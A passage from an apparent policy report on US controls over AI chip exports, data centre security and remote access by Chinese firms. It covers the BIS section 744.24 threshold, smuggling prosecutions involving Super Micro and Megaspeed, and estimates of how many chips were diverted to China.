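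G42 could publish the standard it works to, the name of its assessor and a summary of the results without helping an attacker much, though it has good reasons not to publish its floor plans or the names of its guards. The annual outside assessment in the 2025 guidelines would have been a better basis for trust than a company's own description.

### How strong an attacker to plan for

A data centre's security is hard to judge without some idea of the attacker. RAND, an American research institute, proposed a scale in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* that rates a site by the type of attacker it can probably stop. Each level includes figures for the people, time and money involved in a typical attack.

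| Level | Attacker the site should stop | Typical operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or a disloyal insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's intelligence service in a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
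| 5 | One of the most capable states, treating the theft as a top priority | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

Some of BIS's 2025 requirements resemble RAND's advice, especially the limits on outgoing data and the insider-threat programme, although BIS did not refer to these levels. A data centre that met all the BIS requirements would probably reach level 3 and meet parts of level 4. FedRAMP High was not designed to withstand a year-long attack by a major intelligence service.

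Microsoft's experience shows how hard level 4 is to reach. The company has more money and security staff than almost any other cloud company, but in 2023 hackers whom the US government linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior American officials. One of them was Gina Raimondo, then head of the Commerce Department, which enforces the chip controls.

RAND judged in 2024 that AI developers could not yet reach level 5 and would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. The scale may also overstate the strength of today's defences, because AI systems have become much better since 2024 at finding and exploiting software flaws. A small group can probably now do some of the work that RAND assumed would require a large one.

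The right security level depends on what the data centre holds. An adversary that steals a few servers gains only a little computing power, and level 2 or 3 is probably enough against ordinary thieves. An intelligence service might try to steal the weights of a leading model, because one successful theft could save it the cost of developing the model. A data centre that holds such weights should aim for at least level 4, wherever it is.

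### The supercomputer safeguards of the 1980s

The US government has tried to supervise powerful computers abroad before. In the mid-1980s, India wanted a Cray supercomputer for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. American officials feared that India might use it to design nuclear weapons or missiles, or that Soviet scientists might gain access to it. After long negotiations, the United States agreed to sell India a less powerful model, the Cray X-MP/14, for weather forecasting in Delhi.

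India accepted limits on who could use the computer and what they could run on it, and American personnel monitored its use on site. This was practical because there was only one machine, used mainly for weather forecasting, and someone who knew that field had a fair chance of noticing a program that did something else.

The United States also needed Japan's help, because NEC, Fujitsu and Hitachi made supercomputers too. In the 1980s the two governments agreed to coordinate their export controls and safeguards, so that a buyer could not avoid American conditions by ordering a Japanese machine. Suppliers had to take part in security plans that could include guards, restricted access, records of the programs run, and visits after installation.

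No public evidence shows that India misused the Delhi Cray, so the safeguards seem to have prevented misuse of the machine. They did much less to slow India's computing or its weapons programme. In 1988 the government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, partly in response to the American restrictions. By 1991 the centre had built the PARAM 8000, a supercomputer that linked many processors available on the open market. India tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

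The arrangement with Japan worked while two countries made nearly all the machines. Once ordinary computers caught up with those machines in the 1990s, it no longer made sense to closely supervise a few expensive ones.

The United States has an advantage it lacked in the 1980s, because no ally now sells a close substitute for the leading American chips. But monitoring a data centre is harder now, because a cloud site may have thousands of customers who encrypt their data and expect privacy. Nobody can check every program run in Abu Dhabi as the Americans could in Delhi. Inspectors can still count chips, test locks and look for forbidden equipment, but they have to rely mostly on the operator to learn what customers do with the chips.

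The Indian case also suggests that supervision has political drawbacks. Indian officials resented foreign monitors in a government facility, and the restrictions strengthened the case for building a domestic alternative. A government that buys AI chips today to reduce its dependence on others may react the same way, particularly if American companies can buy the same chips with fewer conditions.

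### What the war with Iran showed

After American and Israeli strikes on Iran began in February 2026, Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against targets across the Gulf. On 1 March, drones directly hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE. Another strike landed near an Amazon site in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon said the attacks damaged buildings and cut power, according to Reuters and other news organisations. Water from the fire-fighting systems caused more damage in some places.

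Cloud companies divide each region into zones, usually with separate buildings and power supplies, so customers can keep working if one zone fails. Amazon had three zones in the UAE, and the attacks badly disrupted two of them. Banks and other businesses reported problems with their online services. Amazon warned that recovery would take time and advised customers to back up their data and consider moving their work to other regions.

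These were general cloud sites rather than giant AI training clusters, but they were the kind of large commercial building that also houses AI chips. Iran's Fars news agency described the strike in Bahrain as deliberate, citing such sites' support for the enemy's armed forces. In early April, Iran's Revolutionary Guards released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the large AI campus that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and other American companies.

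None of the measures in the 2025 guidelines would have stopped these attacks. A perimeter alarm with a 15-minute response is no use against a drone, and a windowless server room may still lose its cooling or electricity. The economics also favour the attacker, since a long-range Iranian drone costs tens of thousands of dollars and one rack of the newest Nvidia chips costs several million.

Air defence can reduce the danger, but it is the responsibility of the host government, which also has airports, refineries and cities to protect. The operator's best defence is to avoid depending on any one site, by storing copies of important data elsewhere and keeping enough spare capacity in another country to run essential services. Moving a chatbot to another country may take hours if the model is already there, but a training run that needs 100,000 linked chips is much harder to move because few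 other sites could run it.

Storing extra copies of a model's weights makes a service harder to interrupt, but each copy is another target for theft. An operator could reduce this risk by encrypting the backups and keeping the keys in a different country until it needs the backups.

Washington loosened its controls on chip exports to the UAE in July despite the war. In *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, Freifeld (2026) links the change to the UAE's growing importance to American strategy on Iran. The alliance may make the chips less likely to end up in China, but it also gives Iran a reason to attack the data centres that hold them. Officials can reasonably accept that risk for services that could move elsewhere, but it is harder to justify for a large share of the computing power on which American AI companies depend.

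### How much security is worth paying for

Strict requirements add little to the cost of the chips, at least for a large operator. Suppose that meeting the 2025 standard costs $10 million, including the outside assessor. For the site with 70,000 H100s, that is about 0.5% of the price of the chips. Even five times that amount would be small compared with the loss from one stolen model.

For a university with 800 H100s, worth $24 million, the same $10 million would add more than 40% to that. The university would also struggle to find staff with the right experience and might wait a year or more for certification. If BIS applied one standard to everyone, many small buyers would give up and rent computing power from Microsoft or Amazon. They might be more secure, but their governments would have less control over their own data.

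The ban on Chinese equipment similarly costs little in a new building, where the owner can choose other suppliers from the start, but an existing operator in Southeast Asia or the Gulf may have to replace working Huawei equipment throughout its network. Vetting staff also takes longer where many engineers have worked for Chinese companies, as in Singapore and Malaysia.

Lax security requirements save money until there is a theft, and the damage then depends on what was stolen. An operator can replace stolen chips, and the thief gets only those chips, but nobody can take back a stolen model. This is a good reason to base the requirements on what a data centre holds as well as its country or size. A university without the weights of a leading model would need locks, an inventory and ordinary cybersecurity, while any site with such weights would need the strictest protection available.

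Export controls cannot achieve this alone, because they do not set a security standard for data centres in the United States. A spy who wants a model will look for the least protected copy, so strict rules for data centres in Abu Dhabi will not help much if that copy is in Virginia or Texas.

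## Who may rent the computing power

A company can use the chips in a well-guarded data centre without stealing anything, by opening an account and renting them. It sends programs and data to the chips over the internet and gets the results back the same way. A developer in Beijing can train a model on servers in Malaysia without sending anyone there.

Chinese companies have rented computing power abroad on a large scale. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) describes how they train models in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. The Institute for Progress estimated in October that remote access could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

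### Why renting was lawful

The EAR apply to exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of goods, software and technology. In January 2009 BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that providing computing power over a network was none of these, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS also did not consider it an export when a foreigner used a program on an American server, as long as the user could not download the program or receive its code.

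This position was reasonable in 2009, when cloud companies mostly sold storage, web hosting and small amounts of processing. Licensing every foreign account would have created a lot of paperwork for little benefit. By the 2020s a customer could rent enough chips to train a leading AI model, but the opinions were still in effect.

From November 2023, an exporter needed a licence to deliver even one H100 to a Chinese-owned company in Kuala Lumpur, but the same company could rent 10,000 of them from a Malaysian firm. Exporters still needed a licence if they knew that the chips would be used for certain weapons or military intelligence purposes, and BIS warned in May 2025 that this could include chips on which a cloud company trained models for Chinese customers. Ordinary commercial training remained lawful after BIS issued its guidance that month, though Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule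 Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* notes that the guidance gave companies more checking to do.

### How section 744.24 works

In its November 2026 rule, BIS added section 744.24 to the EAR to control what AI chips are used for. A supplier now needs a licence to send the chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another D:5 country. The 2009 opinion still applies, though more narrowly, because the rule did not declare that renting out computing power is an export.

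The section covers AI chips, the computers that contain them and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. According to Morrison Foerster, the usual allowance for foreign goods with a small share of controlled US parts does not apply, so a mostly foreign machine with a few American chips is still covered.

The rule depends on what the supplier knows at the time of the sale, and the EAR defines knowledge broadly. A Taiwanese server maker that sells to a Malaysian operator must therefore pay attention to who the operator's customers are. The headquarters test applies to those customers, so a Singapore-registered company with an ultimate parent in Shenzhen counts as Chinese. BIS also covers computing power provided "to or for" such a company, directly or indirectly. That wording seems to include an operator that trains a model on a Chinese client's behalf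 without giving the client a login.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, which converts as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 GB300s

The H100s would need about 1.1 megawatts of power, including cooling. The GB300s would fit in three racks. BIS was more generous in the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let a small buyer in a middle-tier country acquire 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

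TPP measures speed, not the total amount of work. A customer that rents 750 H100s all year gets 6.6 million chip-hours and stays under the threshold. One that rents 1,600 for a weekend exceeds the threshold but gets only about 77,000 chip-hours. If BIS applies the threshold literally, it will restrict large, short rentals more than smaller, long ones.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's introduction to the rule does not make clear whether an operator must add together the computing power it rents to different Chinese customers. It refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in another to computing power for "companies". A cautious operator should use the combined total.

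BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centers", so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing a customer's work between them. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Most large cloud companies connect their sites in some way, so they need to know how closely sites must be connected to count as linked. Morrison Foerster suggests they consider keeping the computing power for Chinese customers separate from the rest.

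The control also applies after delivery. Under the EAR, an in-country transfer includes a change in an item's end use, even if nobody moves or sells the item. An operator that starts providing significant computing power to Chinese companies must therefore get a licence for chips it already has, even if it bought them second-hand and had no part in the original export.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews applications case by case, which is better treatment than Chinese companies get if they want to own the chips abroad. In January it kept a presumption of denial for exports to Chinese-owned companies outside China, even as it eased its policy on sales of chips such as the H200 to China itself. A Shenzhen company that wants to use H200s in Malaysia is therefore more likely to get access by renting them from a Malaysian operator than by buying them.

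Operators that provided significant computing power to Chinese companies before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". Applying by then is not enough, and BIS can take 90 days or longer to decide an application, so even an operator that applied on the first day might not have an answer in time.

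### A customer that grows

Suppose a Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor has 2,000 H100s, all delivered in 2025. A Malaysian bank rents 400 of them and a Japanese carmaker rents 500. A video game company registered in Singapore, whose ultimate parent is in Guangzhou, rents 600. The other 500 are idle.

The whole site has 31.7 million TPP, well over the threshold, but only the game company's share counts. In 2027 the company expands twice.

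| Stage | H100s rented by the game company | TPP | Licence under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original contract | 600 | 9.5 million | No |
| First expansion | 750 | 11.9 million | No |
| Second expansion | 800 | 12.7 million | Yes |

The operator has to get a licence before the second expansion, even though the extra 50 chips have been in the building for two years. It could instead refuse the request or hold the customer at 757 chips.

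Changes elsewhere in the operator's business could also take the total over the threshold. If the game company had also been renting 60 H100s at a linked site, the first expansion would already have brought the total to 810. A second customer with a Chinese parent and 100 H100s would also be enough, if BIS adds customers together.

Newer chips use up the allowance faster. If the game company kept its original 600 H100s and rented one rack of 72 GB300s, its total would be 13.8 million TPP. The operator would need a licence to import that rack in any case, because Malaysia is one of the five countries added in November. But a similar operator in Japan might need a licence only because of section 744.24.

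### What an operator must check

BIS requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including who owns or controls them. Operators that serve companies from D:5 countries must also identify the end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Banks have long made similar "know your customer" checks to prevent money laundering. A careful operator would do roughly the following:

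1. Confirm that the customer exists, using company registers and the identity documents of its directors.
2. Trace its owners to the ultimate parent, and ask about large investors and lenders that might control it in other ways.
3. Ask what the customer will use the chips for and whether the answer fits its size and business. A furniture importer with ten employees has no obvious need for 700 H100s.
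4. Find out whether anyone else will use the account, and forbid resale without permission.
5. Keep checking after the contract starts, by comparing payments, login locations and the number of chips in use with what the customer declared.

An operator can make all these checks without reading the customer's data.

Resellers are the hardest case for the operator. Many cloud companies rent chips in bulk and resell access in smaller amounts, sometimes through another reseller. The operator in Johor may know only the first company in the chain. Since BIS counts indirect access, the operator needs its resellers to run the same checks it does and share the results, but a reseller may not want to reveal its customers to a company that could sell to them directly.

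A large customer can also split its work among several accounts, each below the threshold. Shared directors, payment details or software may reveal the connection if all the accounts are with one operator. But competing operators each see only their own accounts, and they have no shared register where they could check the total. Shell companies can also defeat these checks, as they can the headquarters test.

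Despite these weaknesses, the checks are useful for catching developers who want to train a large model. Training one takes thousands of closely connected chips for weeks or months, which few operators can supply, and a customer with few company records would struggle to explain an order of that size. The checks are much less likely to catch customers who need only a few hundred chips at a time.

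Operators are also likely to make honest mistakes, because being too lax and being too strict both hurt them. An operator may lose access to chips if it misses a customer's Chinese parent company, but if it turns away every customer with a Chinese director or investor, it loses business and treats many innocent companies unfairly. Small operators will probably be too strict, since they cannot afford the investigators and lawyers they would need to avoid both mistakes.

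### Whether earlier rentals were lawful

In its November rule, BIS set terms for the future and also made what Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. Those data centres' suppliers and operators could face penalties for contracts they believed to be legal.

The 2009 and 2014 opinions are the obvious defence. BIS also calls section 744.24 a new control and gave existing services 90 days to get a licence, which would be strange if they were already illegal. Members of Congress had also assumed that renting was legal. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, told colleagues that physical export controls did not cover remote access and that China could "access our tech through the cloud", according to ABC News.

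BIS has a better case against contracts that were rentals in name only. If a Chinese company chose the chips, paid for them in advance and had sole use of them for their working life, while a Malaysian firm held the title, BIS could argue that the Chinese company was the real recipient and that the exporter had therefore needed a licence since 2023. BIS's wording allows this argument. Its May 2026 guidance covered exports "to" Chinese-owned companies, while the November rule describes the same requirement as covering exports "for" them.

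An ordinary rental, in which the operator owned the chips and could give them to another customer, was probably lawful. Courts may take a long time to settle the harder cases. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from most of the usual judicial review of federal regulations, so a company would be more likely to argue that its rental was lawful when defending itself against a penalty than by suing over the rule.

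### Too high or too low

BIS says it wants to keep Chinese companies from using computing power on a scale suited to "training or running" advanced models, but the threshold limits training more effectively than running.

Training a leading model takes far more than 757 H100s. If each chip averages 40% of its peak speed on 16-bit numbers, a typical rate for a well-run cluster, together they perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which the AI Diffusion Rule began to control model weights, would take more than ten years.

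Smaller training runs are possible. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. That would take about five months on 757 such chips. V3 was among the best open-weight models of its time, though newer models are now far better.

Running a model takes much less computing power than training one. A single rack of GB300s has about 20 terabytes of fast memory, enough for many copies of a model whose weights take up 1 terabyte. A Chinese company could therefore run a leading model for many users without the operator it rents from needing a licence. It could also rent just under the limit from each of ten unconnected operators. It would struggle to train one model across all ten, but it could run experiments at each, or use finished models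 to produce training data for new ones.

Critics can also argue that the threshold is too low. Three racks of chips are a small part of a modern data centre, and Chinese banks, carmakers and game companies have ordinary reasons to rent that much outside China. Like the old national cap, the threshold will tighten as chips improve. If they keep improving at the pace of 2020 to 2025, 12 million TPP will equal only about 75 of the leading chips of 2027.

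Early effects suggest the threshold is low enough to hurt Chinese developers. *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reports that Z.AI has fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, and that Moonshot AI warned that losing access abroad could stretch the time between major releases from six months to more than a year. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that "everyone is actually having less compute". Three firms made similar complaints within weeks, which makes it less likely that they are blaming regulators for delays with other causes. Some of the disruption came well before the February deadline, so operators may be cutting off customers instead of waiting for licences.

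A lower threshold would cover more companies that run models, but also many more ordinary businesses, whose applications BIS would have to process. For training, the present threshold is defensible as long as BIS raises it when chips improve. To stop a customer from spreading its work among operators, BIS would do better to let operators compare customer records than to lower the threshold. Morrison Foerster lists the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key subjects for public comment.

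### Can anyone police the recommender exemption?

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security as advanced AI models. The exemption is valuable to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, whose video and shopping services depend on recommendations, and lets them serve foreign customers from nearby data centres.

The same cluster of chips could recommend videos during the day and train a language model at night, so it is hard for the operator to tell what a customer is using it for. Unless the customer allows an inspection, the operator mostly sees how many chips are busy, how much memory and electricity they use, and how much data moves between them.

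These measurements used to distinguish recommenders from language models more clearly. Traditional recommenders spend much of their time looking up entries in huge tables of users and products, so they need a lot of memory and relatively little arithmetic. Language models do far more arithmetic. But the two are becoming more alike, and an operator might easily mistake the training of one for the other. In 2024, researchers at Meta described a recommender with up to 1.5 trillion parameters, built on a design related to that of language models.

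An operator could get better evidence by reserving certain machines for recommendations, allowing only approved software on them and having an outside auditor inspect them without notice. A customer might accept this to keep its service running, although its software is often among its most valuable secrets. A signed promise from the customer would be much weaker evidence, but it would give the operator grounds to end the contract if the promise was false.

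Even with perfect policing, a Chinese company could move its recommender to rented chips in Malaysia and use the chips this frees at home for other models. The gain is smaller if the chips at home are older or less powerful, but the exemption still adds to the company's total computing power. BIS may reasonably have decided to accept this in order to leave shopping and video services alone.

### The Remote Access Security Act

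Congress has been considering a more direct approach than section 744.24. The Remote Access Security Act, which Lawler introduced in 2025, would amend the Export Control Reform Act to let the government control remote access itself, in addition to exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. The House passed it in January 2026, after passing an earlier version in 2024 that the Senate never took up.

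The bill would give BIS a firmer legal basis, because the bureau would no longer have to treat a new customer as a change in a chip's end use. By giving BIS authority over remote access, the bill could also let it apply the same rule to chips abroad and chips that have never left the United States. Section 744.24 does not seem to cover the latter, because it depends on an export, a re-export or a transfer within a foreign country. A Chinese company that loses its servers in Johor might therefore still be able to rent some in Virginia.

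But the bill would give BIS a power without requiring BIS to use it in any particular way. Officials would still have to choose a threshold, define exemptions and decide how much checking to expect of operators. A later administration could also loosen the resulting rules, as it could loosen section 744.24 under current law.

The bill had not become law when ABC News reported on it in mid-November. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

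## How chips are diverted, and how many

Diversion usually begins with a seemingly legal sale to a buyer in a country allowed to receive the chips. Someone then passes them to a buyer, place or use that US rules forbid. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long denied that this was happening to the company's most advanced chips, but acknowledged it to a Senate committee on 3 December 2026, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). People still disagree about how many chips China has received this way and what Nvidia knew. Some estimates combine diversion with the renting of chips abroad to Chinese companies, which is a separate matter.

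### How the chips get to China

Most smuggling involves resale, often through several dealers. Nvidia sells largely through server makers and distributors, so it often has no direct contact with the company that ends up using its chips.

Sellers in China have little need to hide, because owning a US-restricted chip is not generally a crime there. In 2025 Quartz reported that more than 70 distributors were openly marketing restricted processors, many promising delivery within weeks. For GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), reporters met middlemen who matched buyers with suppliers, and repairers who salvaged parts from broken boards.

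A smuggler may also invent an end user by having a front company order servers, supposedly for its own data centre. Inspections can miss this. US prosecutors allege that one group showed inspectors "dummy" servers, replicas of machines it had already sent to China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

Other smugglers disguise the chips. In a Texas case announced in December 2025, prosecutors said that workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an apparently fictitious company, and that shipping papers described the chips as ordinary computer parts.

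*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, corporate data and Southeast Asian trade data to trace how restricted chips probably reach China. The routes include purchases by Chinese universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Kondi works for C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks.

### The Texas guilty plea

Much of the public information about these routes comes from charges that no court has tested. The Texas case, which prosecutors called Operation Gatekeeper, is better established because the main defendants pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful exports. They were Hao Global, a company near Houston, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or roughly 5,300 chips at about $30,000 each.

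The guilty pleas do not cover the relabelling allegation, which prosecutors made in charges against another man. He had not been convicted when they announced the allegation.

The Texas case was large for 2025. In August that year, US authorities arrested two Chinese nationals in California over an alleged scheme that GamersNexus puts at tens of millions of dollars. The first big prosecution of 2026 involved more than 15 times as much money as the Texas case.

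### The Super Micro prosecution

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert servers to China: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, who worked there; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The servers were assembled in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026) puts their total value at about $2.5 billion. That would buy at most 83,000 H100s, and fewer once the cost of the servers' other components is included.

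On 8 December prosecutors added a fourth man, Shuwei Shao, who runs a Chinese electronics company, and linked the scheme to Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company. They accuse Shao of financing purchases and using his companies to hide that the orders were for Megaspeed and customers in China. They also allege that Liaw told a broker to buy more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese front company and ship them to Megaspeed. Some of those servers contained chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300.

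The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) describes the diversion as partly "on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers". Prosecutors say that some of those customers had ties to the Chinese military, and that another of Shao's companies develops components for missile and radar systems. Neither claim shows that the Chinese military used the chips.

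No court has ruled on these allegations. Liaw pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, while Chang and Shao are at large. Sun signed a plea agreement in September, which could make him an important witness but doesn't prove the case against the others.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is the most important buyer in the dispute over diversion because it bought so much. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, says it bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that it bought more than $4.8 billion worth of chips over two years.

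These figures are for purchases, so they do not show how many chips, if any, Megaspeed diverted. Renting out servers that stayed in Malaysia was probably lawful at the time.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026) gives the U.S. government's timeline of the Megaspeed investigation. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025, it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

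Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). Thirteen days later, about 17 months after the visit, BIS added three companies with Megaspeed in their names. Officials may have delayed the listing to protect the investigation, but in the meantime other suppliers had no warning from the list.

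In February 2025, Singapore began its own investigation into false declarations involving servers that had gone through Singapore to Malaysia. A year later, the police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive had committed an offence. But they found that she had knowingly given inaccurate information to play down her role at the company, so they issued a warning and barred her from returning to Singapore.

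Malaysia has announced no conclusion about possible chip diversion through the country. Its police have been investigating since April 2025 whether smugglers used Malaysia as a transit hub or worked through local companies, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026) reports that the trade ministry is separately checking with customs about chips imported by SpeedMatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary.

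Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to carry out a full inventory of its chips. US prosecutors have charged neither the company nor its former chief executive. If outsiders can check the inventory, it could show how many of the chips are still in Megaspeed's data centres and so have not gone to China.

A separate Singaporean case shows how hard it is to follow servers across borders. Singapore has charged five people and six companies over server purchases. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) reports that two of the companies allegedly obtained 917 servers in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. If each server held eight chips, that would be about 7,300 chips. The charges include fraud and money laundering, which prosecutors could prove without showing that any chips reached China. In remarks published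 by Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, a minister explained that following servers abroad is difficult because "we have no visibility beyond our borders."

### What Nvidia has said

In 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", arguing that Nvidia's systems weighed nearly two tons and were easy to track. But Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told Congress that year that diversion was happening and called it "a fact".

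Nvidia's argument that weight makes smuggling difficult holds for a full rack of the newest chips but for little else. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, and one version of the H100 is a card that fits in a backpack. Nvidia also argued that building data centres from smuggled chips made little sense because the company would not service them. The repair shops that GamersNexus found suggest that owners can get at least some of that service elsewhere.

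Huang now accepts that smuggling happens, but says Nvidia follows export rules and cannot control how its chips move through the supply chain. He defended his earlier remarks, saying "I made statements that were truthful" (Bell, 2026, *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*).

Some of the evidence supports Nvidia. The New York prosecutors charged people connected with Super Micro, not Nvidia employees, and front companies and dummy servers would be designed to deceive suppliers too. Nvidia also stopped selling to Megaspeed a year and a half before anyone brought charges linked to that company.

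But Huang's testimony weakens his earlier denials. He told senators that he had learned in 2024 of the US investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips. Nvidia later found out that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres. So when Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, he already knew that officials were investigating one of Nvidia's largest customers in the region. An investigation does not prove that chips reached China, so his statement may have been literally true, but it was misleading.

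Nvidia can plausibly say it did not know what happened to a few servers sold through several dealers, but that claim is harder to accept when a customer has billions of dollars' worth of its chips. US export rules define knowledge broadly, so what officials told Nvidia, and when, could matter legally. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to the company.

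Huang resigned on 12 November over a relationship with Megaspeed's former chief executive, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. President Trump had called for his return and said the government had no evidence that Huang had acted unlawfully. But Trump also said Nvidia should continue its internal investigation into export compliance, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026). Senators want Nvidia's directors to testify as well.

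### How many chips reached China

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Researchers start from court cases, advertisements or trade records and estimate what these leave out, so the results vary widely.

To compare the estimates, it helps to have a figure for China's total computing power. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, published one of the most detailed estimates in April 2026. It found evidence of nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, equal to about a quarter of the computing power that China had acquired legally or made itself. The legal and domestic total was therefore about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and the smuggled share is:

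smuggled share = smuggled chips ÷ (smuggled chips + 1.2 million)

The newest figure comes from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reported on 4 December that the firm's data showed more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. That is about 1 million H100s if the figure includes power for cooling and the rest of the servers, or 2 million if it covers only the chips. The formula gives shares of about 47% and 64%, respectively. Both are probably too high, because China has also gained chips by other means since the end of 2025. The estimate's main weakness is that it relies on the firm's own data, which outsiders cannot easily check.

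In November 2026 Grunewald estimated that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together made up almost half of China's AI computing power. This figure is useful for judging how much American technology Chinese developers can use, but not how much is smuggled, because most of the remote access was legal.

Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* provides a narrower check by comparing Chinese and Malaysian customs figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy at most about 107,000 H100s, or 6% of Epoch AI's median estimate of China's total.

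Smuggling would explain the gap well, since an exporter has more reason to hide a shipment from Malaysian customs than from Chinese customs. But two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going next, so a Malaysian-made server sent through Hong Kong may count as a Chinese import from Malaysia but not as a Malaysian export to China. Also, not every server contains AI chips.

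Epoch AI estimated total chip smuggling through 2025 from indictments and investigative reporting, with an allowance for undetected cases. Its median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 35% of China's computing power and 3% of the world's.

The estimate's weak point is its allowance for undetected smuggling. Journalists and investigators had found evidence of about 45% of the smuggled chips if the median is right, but less than a fifth if the upper figure is. Either is possible, and the number of known cases is not enough to tell which is closer. Some of the known cases also rest on allegations, and a chip missing from a data centre in Indonesia may not have gone to China.

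The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the best-known earlier estimate. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Grunewald co-wrote the paper, so his later figure is not fully independent of it.

Some of the evidence comes from advertisements. CNAS (2025) describes a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers who stated their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per listing for loose cards, implying a total of around 100,000 H100s. Dealers can exaggerate, and several may advertise the same chips, so the researchers called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

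| Estimate | What it covers | Quantity | Share of China's computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanos and colleagues, December 2026 | Restricted Nvidia chips in China | More than 1.5 gigawatts, or 1 to 2 million H100s | 47% to 64%, probably too high |
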